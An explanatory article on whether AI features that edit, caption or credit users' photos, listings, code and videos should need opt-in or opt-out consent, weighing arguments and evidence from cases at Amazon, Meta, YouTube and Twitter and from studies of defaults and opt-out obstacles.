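# Opt-in or opt-out consent for AI features that change what users have made

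## What AI features do to users' work, and the ways of asking permission

Many online services use artificial intelligence (AI) to change things their users have made. For example, a photo app retouches a portrait, a marketplace rewrites the title of a seller's listing, and a programming tool adds a line crediting itself as co-author of someone's code. Anything a user makes or posts through a service, whether text, photos, videos, code or listings, is usually called user-generated content. Because the work appears under the user's name, companies must decide how to get the user's permission to change it. An important part of that decision is the default, meaning what happens if the user does nothing.

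The question became prominent in 2025 and 2026 because companies were building AI into products that people already used. According to *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, this sometimes happened so gradually that a long-time user might not notice. AI use was growing, but many people did not trust the companies developing it. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), chief executive of the browser maker Mozilla, cited Pew figures showing that about half of US adults use AI chatbots, up from a third two years earlier, and that 59% are not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. *You can stop using AI* (Vargas, 2026) covered a UK survey in which most people thought AI was difficult or impossible to avoid. By July 2026, the US radio programme Here & Now had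 taken up the argument in *Opt in or opt out* (2026).

### Editing, annotating and attributing

An edit changes the work itself, such as by sharpening a photo or shortening a title. Amazon told sellers in *Updates to improve your product titles begin on July 27* (2026) that, in every category except media, it would gradually replace titles longer than 75 characters with versions its AI recommended. Anyone who then looks at the listing sees the new title and may well assume the seller wrote it.

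Annotating a work means adding something beside it or on top of it, such as a label, a summary or a caption, without changing the work itself. *How to wipe AI from your life* (Schulz, 2026) describes an iPhone owner who woke after an automatic update to find bad AI summaries at the top of her text conversations. The messages had not changed, but a reader sees the summary first, and a wrong summary can mislead them about what the senders wrote.

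Attributing a work means attaching a statement of who or what made it. A co-author line on a programmer's code, for example, doesn't change how the code runs, but it changes who gets the credit or blame. A "made with AI" tag is also an attribution, though it looks like an annotation, because it identifies who or what made the work. Small choices of wording matter in such tags. *Writing for machine-assisted experiences*, a style guide from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, recommends active verbs for people (add, write, edit, review) and "generated by" for the software, to keep attention on the person.

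One AI feature can sharpen a photo, caption it "Sunset over the harbour" and stamp it "enhanced with AI". A single yes or no covers all three changes, though a user might be glad of the sharpening, indifferent to the caption and annoyed by the stamp.

In a related case, the company's software acts on the work only when another user asks it to. A setting on the owner's account lets other people alter the owner's pictures or make new ones from them. Meta's image-generation tool for Instagram, which the company had paused by late July 2026, used people's content this way by default, according to the law firm CMS. The owner's original stays in place, but a new picture is in circulation, and someone other than the owner or the company decided to make it.

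### Six ways of getting permission

A hypothetical app lets people keep and share holiday photos, and the company adds an AI feature that sharpens blurred pictures. One user, Marta, already has 400 photos in the app and has just come home from Crete with thirty more. She has not heard of the feature. The company's choice among six designs determines what happens to her pictures. The designs appear here in order of how much agreement the company needs from her before a sharpened picture can replace an original, starting with the most.

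When the app asks for approval of each change, it shows Marta a sharpened version next to the original and changes nothing until she accepts it. If she never looks, all thirty photos stay as she took them. Accepting one sharpened photo does not approve the other twenty-nine, which protects her but also means she has to make thirty decisions.

A prompted choice replaces the thirty decisions with one. When Marta next opens the app, a screen asks whether she wants her photos sharpened. She has to press yes or no before going on, and neither is selected in advance. If she closes the app instead, her photos stay as they are and the screen appears again the next time she opens it. Both answers have to let her into the app. Feng, Yao and Sadeh, in *A Design Space for Privacy Choices*, a 2021 classification of privacy settings, warn that agreements presented during set-up push people towards whichever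 answer lets them use the product. If "no" locked Marta out of her own albums, she would have to accept sharpening or stop using the app.

Opt-in means that the feature stays off until the user turns it on or agrees to it. The company can advertise it with a banner, but if Marta ignores the banner, she keeps her original photos. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI assistants in encrypted messaging, defines opt-in by the user's affirmative step, such as clicking a button or checking a box. A box that is already ticked isn't opt-in under this definition, even if the screen calls it that, because a user who ignores the box gets the feature.

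Approval by silence is the first of these designs in which a user who does nothing ends up with a changed photo. The company shows Marta the sharpened versions and gives her a date, say two weeks away, when they will replace the originals unless she has objected. Amazon handles some AI changes to listings this way. In *Use new dashboard to view changes to your brand's product detail pages*, it told brands that it would publish any suggestion they had not addressed within 14 days. Mansour Norouzi, an advertising executive, said in PPC Land's *Amazon forces 14 day review window on AI rewritten product titles* that if nobody is watching, "Amazon's version becomes your live title by default." To a seller who answers promptly, this can feel just like approval of each change, because the seller sees the same proposal and has the same chance to refuse it. The outcome differs only for a seller who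 is away, is busy or never saw the message.

Opt-out means that the feature is on until the user turns it off. The app sharpens Marta's Crete photos as she uploads them, and she and her friends end up with sharpened photos unless she finds the switch and turns the feature off.

The term "opt-out" is used inconsistently. As the name of a design, it means only that the feature starts on. People also say they are "opting out" when they turn off something they once agreed to, and Knodel and colleagues use the word for that kind of withdrawal too. Feng and colleagues call the design where the feature starts on "opt-in as the default", because the user starts out opted in, and their "opt-out as the default" is what most other people call opt-in. Anyone comparing studies has to disregard the label and check what happens to a user who does nothing.

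The last arrangement gives users no choice. The app sharpens every photo and has no switch, so Marta can refuse only by no longer posting. The company may still say that she agreed. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) quotes terms from Reddit and Pinterest under which using the service binds the user to all of the terms. Such an agreement may or may not count as consent in law, but it involves no decision about sharpening.

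### Details that the name of a design leaves open

Two companies can both truthfully call a design opt-out and leave Marta with very different albums, depending largely on when she hears about a change. If she hears before publication, she can stop a bad edit while she is still the only person who has seen it, but if she hears afterwards, her friends may have seen the picture first. Amazon offers some of each. Its dashboard shows pending AI suggestions and lists changes the company made to a brand's listings over the last 60 days. People can also miss a notice even when it is available. One seller replied to the announcement by asking whether Amazon would alert sellers to new entries or they would have to check the dashboard every day.

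A refusal may cover the whole account or only one item. An account-wide switch is quick, but Marta might want her landscapes sharpened and her grandmother's face left alone. Refusing item by item allows that but becomes tedious if the proposals keep coming. Some companies offer only one of the two. ChannelX (2025), a trade publication for online sellers, pointed out that sellers could reject particular AI updates through Amazon's tool at the time, but could not opt in to or out of the whole service. A third option, between these two, is to refuse a type of feature. The controls that Enzor-DeMeo describes for Mozilla's Firefox browser let people turn off some or all AI features.

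Old content raises a separate difficulty because users posted it before the feature existed. Marta could not have had sharpening in mind when she uploaded her 400 earlier photos. A company can limit a feature to new uploads or run it over the whole archive, as Amazon did when it applied its title rule to listings already on sale. The choice matters most for people who have stopped using a service, because they are the least likely to see a notice or find a switch. It also matters under opt-in, since Marta may press "yes" with Crete in mind and then discover that ten years of albums look different.

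Turning a feature off stops the next change but does not by itself undo the last one. For a user to get her original back, the company must have kept the file and must give her a way to restore it, which can be one tap or a letter to customer support. Amazon told sellers who missed the 14-day window that they could still request changes through its "Contact Us" page, which is slower than a "restore" button. Im, Dimond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Yes* that consent should be revertible. The paper applies the idea of affirmative consent, taken from feminist work on preventing sexual assault, to social platforms. Its proposals include a profile page on which users could roll back posts, comments and tags much as programmers roll back code.

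When other users make altered versions of someone's picture, the original is unchanged, so restoring it does not solve the problem. The owner wants the altered versions deleted. CMS noted that, with Meta's tool, it was unclear whether images already generated would be kept or deleted even after people had opted out.

### Consent to a change and consent to training

Companies may also ask users for permission to train AI on their work, or train on it without asking. Training means building or improving an AI model by running large numbers of examples through it. Training a model on Marta's photos doesn't change her album. Her company can also sharpen the photos, which does change the album, without training a model on them. She might reasonably like the sharpening but object to her family's faces being used for training, or accept the training but not want anyone to alter her pictures.

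The chatbot service Claude.ai's move from opt-in to opt-out consent, announced in August 2025, is a clear example of the training question. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded that the company behind it, Anthropic, had previously trained on users' conversations only if they had enabled a setting, but from late September would do so unless they disabled it. The change did not alter anything users had written.

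The two permissions also differ in what a user can take back. An edit can be reversed if somebody kept the original, but training mostly can't be. EFF says that a company typically cannot remove the influence of data from a model once it has trained on that data, and Knodel and colleagues want services to tell users plainly that opting out of training works only from that point forward. Marta can also see an edit, but nothing in her album would show her that training had taken place.

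People confuse opting out of AI features with opting out of AI training partly because the same words are used for both. A user who wants to turn off an AI feature and searches the settings for "opt out" may find a switch that affects only training. Advice for the public often has to cover both. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) covers them on one page, but it distinguishes between them and notes that people who like AI features may still not want their work used for training. Terms of service add to the confusion by combining many permissions in one agreement. The Reddit terms quoted in *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* combine the rules for using the site with its privacy policy, and using the service counts as consent to the data collection described there.

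Correcting a bad AI edit can plausibly serve both purposes, because the correction fixes the user's work and is also a useful example of what the AI should have done. In *New AI-generat Product Attribute Enrichment*, a post on Amazon's forum for sellers, an anonymous seller complains that the company's AI is proposing nonsensical changes to listings, then accuses Amazon of exploiting sellers' labour to train it. The seller inferred this from having to supply the right answers by hand, which suggests that Amazon trained on those answers but does not establish it. The two complaints would also need different remedies. Amazon could promise not to train on the corrections and still leave the nonsense in the listings. Letting sellers switch off the edits would not affect corrections the company already had.

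Im and colleagues argue that consent should be specific, so that agreeing to one action does not imply agreeing to another. They had dealings between people in mind, but the same principle also gives companies a reason to ask users for each permission separately. Knodel and colleagues, taking a more practical approach, suggest that services consider one choice for using an AI feature and a separate one for training on that use. Even with both choices, Marta would not control everything. As EFF warns, a company that has agreed not to train on someone's data may still keep it for other reasons, and if the sharpening runs on the company's servers, her photos have to go there whatever she has said about training.

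## The case for asking first

Supporters of opt-in think a company should get a user's agreement before its AI changes anything the user made. Many of them objected in July 2026 when Meta's Muse Image tool let strangers put people from public Instagram accounts into AI pictures unless the account holder had switched the setting off. Tubefilter (2026) reported that the talent agency Creative Artists Agency called on Meta to "make protection the default on Muse Image, not the exception" and to let people opt in. Ticong (2026), in *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent*, quoted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA demanding a "clear and conspicuous" opt-in. Thorin Klosowski, a privacy activist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said the setting "should absolutely be opt-in".

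CAA also wanted creators to be able to restrict how others use their work and to prevent endorsements they had not authorised, Axios reported in *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*. SAG-AFTRA's leaders also objected to opt-out on economic grounds, telling members that OpenAI's "opt-out" approach to copyright in the video generator Sora 2 "threatens the economic foundation of our entire industry", according to the entertainment news site TheWrap. Performers and artists sell permission to use their work, and a company has less reason to buy that permission if it may use the work until they object.

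Supporters of consent ask for different things. Under an agreement between SAG-AFTRA and Narrativ, a platform for digital copies of performers' voices, a performer receives the draft of each advertisement and can accept or decline it. That amounts to approval of each change, which goes further than opt-in. EFF asks for less in its general advice, saying that people should always be able to opt out of AI training and that it would "really be nice" if they could get rid of AI features they don't want. Enzor-DeMeo wrote that AI "should always be a choice for our users", but the switch Mozilla built to turn features off also gives users a choice.

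The rule that fits edits most directly comes from ZURB, a design firm. Its *Your Users Are Voting No on Your AI Features* advises companies to check what happens to a user who never touched a setting, and to make the AI action opt-in if the default alters that user's content. The statements about Muse Image concern people's faces in pictures that strangers made, so they apply only partly to a company's edits of a user's own work. Five arguments support asking before such edits, though only one or two apply to some changes. Studies of how hard companies make it to refuse strengthen one of the five, that the company should do the work of finding out.

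### Work that appears under someone's name

Readers and buyers usually assume that whatever appears under a person's name is what that person chose to say or show. When a company edits the work, the author's name stays on it. Nobody should have to answer for words or looks they did not agree to, so the company needs the author's agreement before it makes the edit.

Unwanted changes can do the most harm to people who earn a living from what they post. Ticong notes that a fabricated picture can falsely suggest that someone endorsed a product or took part in an event, and that creators and small businesses often depend on their public profiles for income or credibility. An edited listing can do similar damage on a smaller scale. If an AI shortens a seller's title and drops the words "for parts only", the buyer who receives a broken camera will blame the seller.

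The case for asking first depends largely on whether an audience would read the change as the author's own. A photo app that compresses a picture changes the file, but hardly anyone would think the photographer had said something different. People would be more likely to think so if the app smoothed a face or added a caption. Sharpening is harder to classify, since the photographer may have blurred the background on purpose. The case is weaker for an annotation that plainly comes from the company, such as a summary with the company's name on it. It is strong for a co-author line, which states who did the work.

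### Users who do not know there is a question

People can't agree to something unless they know they are being asked. Many users of a feature that is on by default have never heard of it, so the company cannot take their silence as agreement. In *The Default Is the Decision*, Safahi (2026) draws this lesson from a career in payments and financial technology. Rules govern whether a bank may share the data of customers who haven't objected. He writes that such rules exist because the industry learned that "they could have changed it" is not consent.

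Users are unlikely to look for a setting if nothing prompts them to. Axios reported that Meta did not tell Instagram users when someone made a picture of them. Klosowski argued that people who had posted photos years earlier could not have expected an AI image generator to use those photos. An ethics blog at Santa Clara University describes an event app that booked AI-generated meetings for attendees at random.

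Dash (2025), who has written terms of service himself, gives little weight in *The Internet of Consent* to companies' argument that users accepted them. People tick "I agree" without reading, he says, and the terms generally let the company change them at any time. Even a user who read every word in 2019 would have learned nothing about a feature the company added in 2026. Scientists who study people have to meet a higher standard. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* describes how research participants learn a study's aims, procedures and risks in advance, and can nearly always withdraw. A photo app doesn't need all of that to sharpen a holiday picture, but it can at least tell Marta beforehand what it will do.

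The argument no longer holds once a user has read a notice. An Amazon seller who read and understood the message about a new title, then let the 14 days run out, knew there was a question. But Amazon cannot tell this seller's silence from that of a seller who was on holiday.

### Who should have to find out

The work of arranging consent should fall on whoever can do it most easily, which is the company. It knows what its feature does and whose work it will change, and it can ask everyone one question on one screen. If it does not ask, each user has to hear about the change, find the setting and work out what it does, and then repeat all this on every other service.

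Asking first takes users' time, but it can take less than leaving them to find an opt-out switch. Suppose an app has a million users and each spends five seconds answering a consent screen. That adds up to about 1,400 hours. Finding a buried switch might take three minutes, so if the one user in ten who wants to refuse looks for it, their searching adds up to 5,000 hours. On these invented figures, asking takes less time overall whenever more than about 3% of users would refuse. The comparison leaves out users who would have refused but never found the switch, and whose work changes anyway.

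The same reasoning counts against a form of opt-in in which the company leaves the feature off and never mentions it, because people who would like the feature then have to find it themselves. The argument therefore supports asking users whether they want it.

### How hard refusing can be

Opting out may take longer than three minutes, depending on how a company designs the process. In *Good Luck Opting Out*, a study for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, Kraczon and Sherman (2026) examined how 38 companies let people refuse the sale and sharing of their personal data. They chose mostly larger companies, with an emphasis on data that can put people in danger, for instance from stalkers. The sample was made up of 15 data brokers (companies that trade in personal information), four social media companies, nine other large technology companies or products,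 six sellers of surveillance technology and four dating apps.

From earlier research, federal guidance, state privacy laws and their own experience, they drew up 24 criteria, such as whether the homepage clearly linked to the opt-out page. Each author then went through the companies' processes separately in a private browser window, stopping just before the final submission, and the two compared notes afterwards. They counted these obstacles:

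| Obstacle | Companies, out of 38 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing or misleading wording | More than 20 | Spokeo, which sells profiles of people, warned that a removed listing might reappear without notice |
| No clear link from the privacy policy | At least 17 | Amazon |
| No clear link from the homepage | At least 15 | TikTok |
| Several separate forms | At least 15 | Epsilon took "do not sell" and "do not share" as two requests |
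| No clear statement of the opt-out's limits | At least 14 | OpenAI did not make plain that it might keep data it had already collected for training |
| Users had to log in or pay | 11 or 12 (the study gives both) | Whitepages put some of the listings that people wanted to remove behind a paywall |
| A privacy form without the relevant choice | 6 | Palantir |
| Preselected boxes or switches | 4 | Bumble |

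The colours of Bumble's switch were also confusing. When "Do not sell or share my personal information" was set to "off", Bumble could sell the data. But the "off" label was grey and the "on" label stood out in black on white, so a user could easily think they had already refused.

These figures concern data sales and apply only partly to AI edits. Kraczon and Sherman did not pick companies at random, and because they did not log in, they may have missed controls inside people's accounts, as they acknowledge for Meta and some others. A user who wants to stop an app from editing their photos already has an account, so having to log in would hardly matter, but a misleading switch would matter just as much. Kraczon and Sherman would prefer laws that limit what companies may collect and use, rather than an opt-in rule. They argue that even a flawless opt-out process would take too much of people's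 time.

*Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) looked at AI features directly. Over four months, starting in September 2024, the researchers gathered 90 screenshots and descriptions of AI-related changes from 53 programs and apps that had previously worked without generative AI. They grouped the examples by tactic and compared the groups with an existing catalogue of deceptive designs.

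Some of the examples involve users' own work. The sports app Strava introduced AI comments on people's activities and gave them no way to turn the comments off. YouTube began dubbing videos automatically, and as far as the researchers knew, users could stop this only one video at a time. In Notion, a program for notes and databases, each new database came with an AI summary field, which users could "ignore" but could not delete as they could other fields. These programs rarely let users refuse outright, and often the closest option was a button marked "maybe later".

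This was a convenience sample. The examples came from software the researchers used, from colleagues, friends and family, and from open calls on the social network Mastodon, where people with a complaint were probably the most likely to reply. Beignon and colleagues say the collection is not representative and therefore give no percentages. Their main concern was AI's environmental impact, and much of what they describe, such as banners and brightly coloured icons, advertises AI without changing anyone's work. The examples are good evidence that widely used software contains such designs, but they don't show how common the designs are.

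Meta's handling of consent to AI training suggests that companies often choose to make opting out difficult. Knodel and colleagues report that Brazilian users had to go through eight steps to reach an opt-out form and received no direct notice of the new policy, while users in the EU got emails and app notifications. Brazil's regulator suspended the policy and lifted the suspension only after Meta made fixes.

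### Finished work and users who do nothing

Someone who posts a photo or a listing has already decided how it should look, and anyone else who wants to change it needs the owner's permission. A user who does nothing has not given permission, so the work should stay as it was. Unlike the argument from ignorance, this argument also applies to users who knew they had a choice. If Marta reads the notice about sharpening, means to think it over and forgets, she still hasn't given anyone permission to change her photos.

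Knodel and colleagues make a similar argument about encrypted messaging, which only the sender and recipients can read. If AI assistants are off by default, users who do nothing keep the protection they had, and only people who explicitly want the assistant give any of it up. The blogger Hidde also begs companies to run generative AI only for users who have indicated that they want it, but for a different reason: it uses energy and water, and may raise other people's bills. That reason applies equally to features that don't change users' work.

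Encryption also illustrates a drawback of opt-in. Meta ended encrypted direct messages on Instagram in May 2026, saying that very few people had opted in. EFF, which regretted the loss, described the feature as "opt-in, and therefore rarely used". Sifaoui (2026), in *Built to fail*, argued that making encryption opt-in and limiting it to some regions had held down its use, whatever users preferred. By the same logic, opt-in for AI edits will leave out many people who would have enjoyed them. Supporters of asking first can still consistently want encryption on by default and AI edits off, because encryption, unlike an AI edit, doesn't change what the author wrote.

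The argument is clearest for work that is already online. If an app has sharpened every picture since Marta joined, it is less obvious what leaving her next upload "as it was" would mean.

### Changes that an audience has already seen

A company should get permission before an AI feature edits published work, because restoring the original later does not fully undo the harm. It corrects the page, but it does not reach people who have already seen the edit or change the copies they have made.

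Ticong notes that people can copy and repost an unwanted picture without the person in it seeing the original, and that pictures already made with Muse Image stayed available after an account holder turned the setting off. SAN's *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* reports that Meta withdrew the account-tagging part of the tool three days after launch. That was fast for a large company, but people could still make pictures before the withdrawal.

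How much this matters depends on the audience. If the app sharpens an album that only Marta opens, she loses very little as long as the company kept the originals and she can restore them. A freelance photographer may lose a job if a client opens the portfolio before a bad edit is undone. The argument doesn't always require opt-in, because when silence counts as approval, an attentive user can still stop a bad edit before anyone sees it. An inattentive user can't, and is also likely to be among the last to notice what the edit did.

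### Whether people would read the requests

The most serious objection to asking first is that people stop reading when companies ask too often. They press whatever clears the screen, and the company then has a record of consent that means no more than silence. Cookie banners have been everywhere since the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, took effect, and Knodel and colleagues, who recommend opt-in, acknowledge that many people easily dismiss them. Dash's point about unread terms of service is also a problem for supporters of opt-in, because ticking "I agree" is an affirmative step too.

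Supporters can reply that companies would need to ask only about features that edit, annotate or credit a user's own work. Many AI features, such as spam filters and chatbots, do not change anything a user has made, so requests would be much rarer. Each request could also be more concrete. The first time the app offers to sharpen a picture, it can show Marta her own photo before and after the change, which is probably easier to understand than a paragraph about data processing.

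A company can offer an opt-in feature through a visible button, without interrupting anyone. Pop-ups are riskier, because a company that wants a yes can make that answer more prominent or keep asking. The "maybe later" buttons that Beignon and colleagues collected allow a company to ask again. A limit on repeat requests would help, and California already has one for data sales. Under a provision that Kraczon and Sherman reproduce, a company must wait at least 12 months after someone refuses before asking them to reconsider.

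Even carefully considered consent may mean little if people lose too much by refusing. SAG-AFTRA tells performers that producers must give them clear notice before scanning them to create a digital replica, but can still refuse to hire someone who does not consent. An app can avoid this problem more easily than a film producer can. Knodel and colleagues want messaging services to ask for consent to each AI feature separately from consent to the service, so that users can refuse a feature and still use the service.

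Limiting requests to a user's own work helps least when the user has a lot of it. A shop owner with 5,000 listings could still get 5,000 requests to approve new titles. The company could instead ask once for the whole account, but a single yes would let it publish thousands of new titles that the owner has never read.

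## The case for switching features on and letting users refuse

Product teams that prefer opt-out expect that if a feature is off by default, few of the people who would like it will use it. When Russ Cox, who led work on Google's programming language Go, first proposed that Go's tools send usage data to their developers, he wrote that the system would be on by default but that opting out would be "easy, effective, and persistent", according to a reply in *Go and telemetry* (2023) that quotes him. Usage data doesn't change anyone's code, but the same standard suits AI edits: users should be able to find the switch, it should stop the feature, and no update should turn the feature back on. Many of the opt-out processes that Kraczon and Sherman examined would fail this standard. Even a good switch doesn't satisfy everyone. The programmer who quoted Cox called opt-out "a non-starter" about half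 an hour after the announcement.

Six arguments support starting with the feature on. Some of them work much better for captions than for retouched photos.

### Features that people never find

In 2016 Twitter began letting users write descriptions of their images for blind people, whose screen readers need text to read aloud. Users had to tick a box in their accessibility settings before they could see the option. For *It's almost like they're trying to hide it* (2019), Gleason, Carrington and colleagues collected 1.09 million tweets with images and found descriptions on only 0.1% of them. Of the 50 most-followed accounts, 47 had never used the feature. The researchers suggested that Twitter turn the option on by default.

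Even users who had found the option and ticked the box described only about half their images. In interviews, they said they forgot, had no time or did not know what to write. Even after Twitter had made the option widely available, as many as 98% of images had no description, according to *Alt-Text with Context* (2023). AI that writes the description needs no effort from the user, which is why product teams want it on from the start.

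A company can also get more people to use an option by making it more visible. The blog post *Image descriptions on Bluesky* (Digital Seams, 2025) examined about 2.85 million records of image posts on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, and found user-written descriptions on 19.9% of posts. Bluesky displays the option more prominently than Twitter does and has a setting that requires a description before posting. It also attracts different people, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the design.

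Many people don't take up an option even when a company advertises it heavily. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which an electricity utility in Sacramento, California, introduced prices that rose on summer afternoons. The utility chose at random which households had to sign up and which it would enrol unless they refused. It posted two information packs to the first group, hung notices on their doors and phoned them for two months, and about 20% signed up. In the second group, over 95% were on the new prices at the start and about 90% still were at the end of the second summer. Fowlie and colleagues concluded that inattention explained the difference between the groups better than the effort of switching did.

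However, someone who ignores an invitation to turn a feature on will probably also ignore a notice that it is already on. The argument from inattention justifies opt-out only if most people who never turn a feature on would want it if they thought about it, and a low sign-up rate can't establish that.

### Judging a feature by its results

Product teams argue that people often turn down features they would enjoy using when they have only a description to go on. Marta can learn very little from a phrase such as "improves clarity" about what the app will do to her holiday photos. Once it has sharpened them, she can see that the sea looks better and her mother's skin looks strange. Some results also appear only after publication. The maker of a cooking video can't learn from a preview whether a Spanish version will find an audience in Mexico.

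The electricity trial gives this argument some support. Customers who had neither signed up nor refused cut their use at the most expensive times by more in the second summer than in the first, while the volunteers' cuts shrank. The passive customers may have learned from experience, or more of them may have started paying attention.

But even after experience with the new prices, customers who would pay more unless they changed their habits were no quicker to drop out than anyone else. Households whose bills had risen by more than 20% made larger cuts the following year, perhaps because the increase caught their attention. Marta gets no bill when a photo is sharpened, so she could easily go a year without noticing the change.

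Users can learn from a feature that is already on only if they notice what it did, compare the result with the original and can undo the change before it harms them. If they could learn just as much from a private preview, the company doesn't need to publish the altered version first. This argument therefore suits dubbing, where the audience's response matters, better than sharpening.

### What volunteers can't show

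A company that tests an AI feature on people who opted in learns only how it works for those people. Someone who turns on photo retouching probably likes retouched photos already and may forgive a few bad ones. The company could release a feature that other users dislike, or drop one that would have helped people who never opt in.

Fowlie and colleagues found that households that had signed up cut their use by 0.66 kilowatt-hours (kWh) an hour during the hours with the highest prices. Because the utility had assigned households to groups at random, the researchers could also work out how passive customers responded. Averaged over every household, including those not on the plan, the cut was 0.129 kWh in the group that had to sign up and 0.305 kWh in the group enrolled unless they refused. The difference of 0.176 kWh came from the passive customers, who made up a little over 70% of households,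 so each of them cut about 0.24 kWh on average. Volunteers cut about 2.7 times as much. A utility that tested the plan only on volunteers would have expected about twice the saving per customer that default enrolment produced.

Medical researchers have the same problem. Junghans, Feder and colleagues (2005), in *Recruiting patients to medical research*, randomly divided 510 patients with angina, a heart condition that causes chest pain, into two groups. Patients in the first group had to reply if they were willing to take part in a study, while researchers phoned those in the second unless they had declined. In the first group, 38% of patients came to the clinic, compared with 50% in the second. The patients who came from the first group were also healthier, with angina limiting the daily activities of 9% of them, compared with 20% of those from the second.

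A newer trial found a larger gap in recruitment but less certain differences between the people recruited. Shah, Coratti and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of opt-in versus opt-out framing on trial recruitment*, emailed 5,176 patients with narrowed arteries about an exercise study. Enrolment was 1.0% among those who received only an invitation and 3.6% among those told that a coordinator would call to enrol them unless they opted out. The people recruited through the opt-out email included a higher proportion of Black patients and people on low incomes, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only 84 people enrolled, the trial could easily have missed real differences.

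In both medical trials the opt-out method included phone calls, so the calls may explain part of the effect. The researchers treated silence as permission to contact patients, but enrolled only those who agreed. Junghans and colleagues defended contacting patients this way only for low-risk studies in which patients are informed, nobody presses them and researchers accept a refusal without question. An app that followed this example would ask a random selection of users whether they wanted to try sharpening, then ask again if they didn't answer.

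That would still leave out everyone who said no. A company that needs to know how a feature works for all kinds of users may have to try it on some who haven't agreed, but a few thousand people chosen at random would usually be enough. The argument can therefore support a short experiment, provided the team is willing to drop the feature if ordinary users dislike it. It doesn't justify leaving the feature on for millions of people after the experiment ends.

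### Defaults that informed users would choose

There is always a default, even when a company does nothing. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that default rules inevitably influence what people choose, so institutions should steer people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose something else. A company could apply this by picking the setting that most users would choose if they understood the feature. If most people would want their blurred photos sharpened, turning sharpening on by default saves them from having to do it themselves, and the rest can turn it off.

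Product teams can answer the objection that authors have already decided how finished work should look by saying that this is true of only some work. Marta probably chose the view in her photo, but she may not have chosen the blur.

To use the theory honestly, a company needs to know what informed users would choose, and it can't infer this from how many people leave a feature on. The electricity utility enrolled customers in two different plans, and over 95% initially stayed on each, though without changing their habits, about half of households would have saved money on one plan and only about a third on the other.

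Majority support may also not be enough to justify turning a feature on by default. Suppose sharpening gives 70 of every 100 users a small gain and each of the other 30 a loss three times as large. Counting each gain as 1, the losses total 90 and the gains 70, so the default does more harm than good even though most people would choose the feature. If 20 of the 30 turn it off in time, the losses fall to 30 and the default does more good than harm. The case for opt-out therefore depends on how easily people can refuse.

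### Where processing ends and alteration begins

Photo and video services have always compressed files, resized pictures and converted videos to play on different devices without asking users, and hardly anyone objects. Some product teams see AI enhancement as the same kind of change, and YouTube made a similar argument in 2025 to defend its processing of some creators' videos.

What engineers are trying to achieve separates processing from alteration better than the size of the change does. Heavy compression can destroy the fine grain that a photographer wanted, while mild sharpening may be almost invisible. But compression is meant to make a smaller file that looks like the original, so any visible difference is a fault, whereas retouching is meant to look different. Compression is also part of what the user asked for, since a service has to send the video to phones with slow connections,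 but nobody needs a smoother face to share a portrait.

This test is hard to apply to some features, such as AI photo compression that may fill in missing detail with plausible guesses. The result usually looks faithful, but a guess could change a number on a street sign. Viewers may then believe something false even though the designers want to preserve the original, so the company also has to consider what an audience would conclude from the picture.

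According to YouTube's *Use automatic dubbing*, translated soundtracks are on by default for eligible creators, but lip sync, which alters the image of a speaker's mouth to match the new words, is off until the creator ticks a box. The reason may be a principle about altering someone's face, but it could equally be caution about a new product, since lip sync is still experimental.

The argument from past practice applies only to AI changes that have the same aim as compression, and most retouching and rewriting has a different aim. The argument also depends on users having accepted the older processing, but many never knew about it.

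### Additions that serve other people

Someone who posts a photo without a description usually doesn't object to having one, but a blind reader can't tell what the photo shows. Product teams therefore argue that the author's inaction shouldn't determine whether the photo gets a description. When Facebook launched automatic descriptions, Fortune (2016) gave the example of a pizza photo captioned "Sunday night splurge!", which means little to someone who can't see the pizza. Matt King, an accessibility specialist at the company, said the tool promoted "equal access to information".

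YouTube and Facebook set out the defaults for three such features in YouTube's *Use automatic captioning*, its dubbing guide and Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021):

| Feature | Default | Author's control | Figures on use or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube captions | YouTube publishes them on uploaded videos when available | Edit or remove text, video by video | YouTube warns of errors but gives no rate |
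| Facebook image descriptions | Every photo gets a short description for screen readers | Replace the text | 80–90% accuracy on about 100 concepts in 2016; more than 1,200 concepts by 2021 |
| YouTube dubbing | On for eligible creators | Turn it off for the channel, review dubs before publication, or delete them, but not edit them | Over 6 million people a day watched at least 10 minutes in December 2025; no error rate given |

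Captions and image descriptions do authors little harm, because they leave the soundtrack and the picture unchanged. Captions do sometimes depart from the speaker's words on purpose. YouTube replaces potentially inappropriate words with a blank unless the creator changes a setting. Creators have to turn captions on for each live stream.

Errors mostly harm the people the feature is meant to help, since a blind reader can't check a description against the photo. Facebook begins each description with "May be" and says it left out concepts it could not identify reliably. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) accepts that a vague description can be better than none, but warns that some AI descriptions are wrong and that companies may neglect tools for writing better ones. It says human descriptions should come first and AI descriptions should be labelled. Human descriptions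 are worth protecting, since Gleason and colleagues rated 83.4% of those in their English sample as high quality.

Dubbing is closer to an edit because viewers hear the dub instead of the author. In some languages, YouTube's software imitates the speaker's pitch and intonation, so a mistranslated sentence can sound like something the speaker said. When Beignon and colleagues collected their examples, they knew of no way to stop dubbing for a whole channel. Creators have since gained some control, but they still can't correct individual sentences. YouTube (2026) reports that it is building tools to adjust dubs.

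Not all viewers want dubs either. PPC Land reported growing complaints in April 2025 that viewers could not turn them off everywhere. YouTube has since added a preferred-language setting. If a viewer hasn't set it, YouTube selects a language based on their watch history, according to *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*. The 6 million daily viewers therefore probably include many who never chose a dub.

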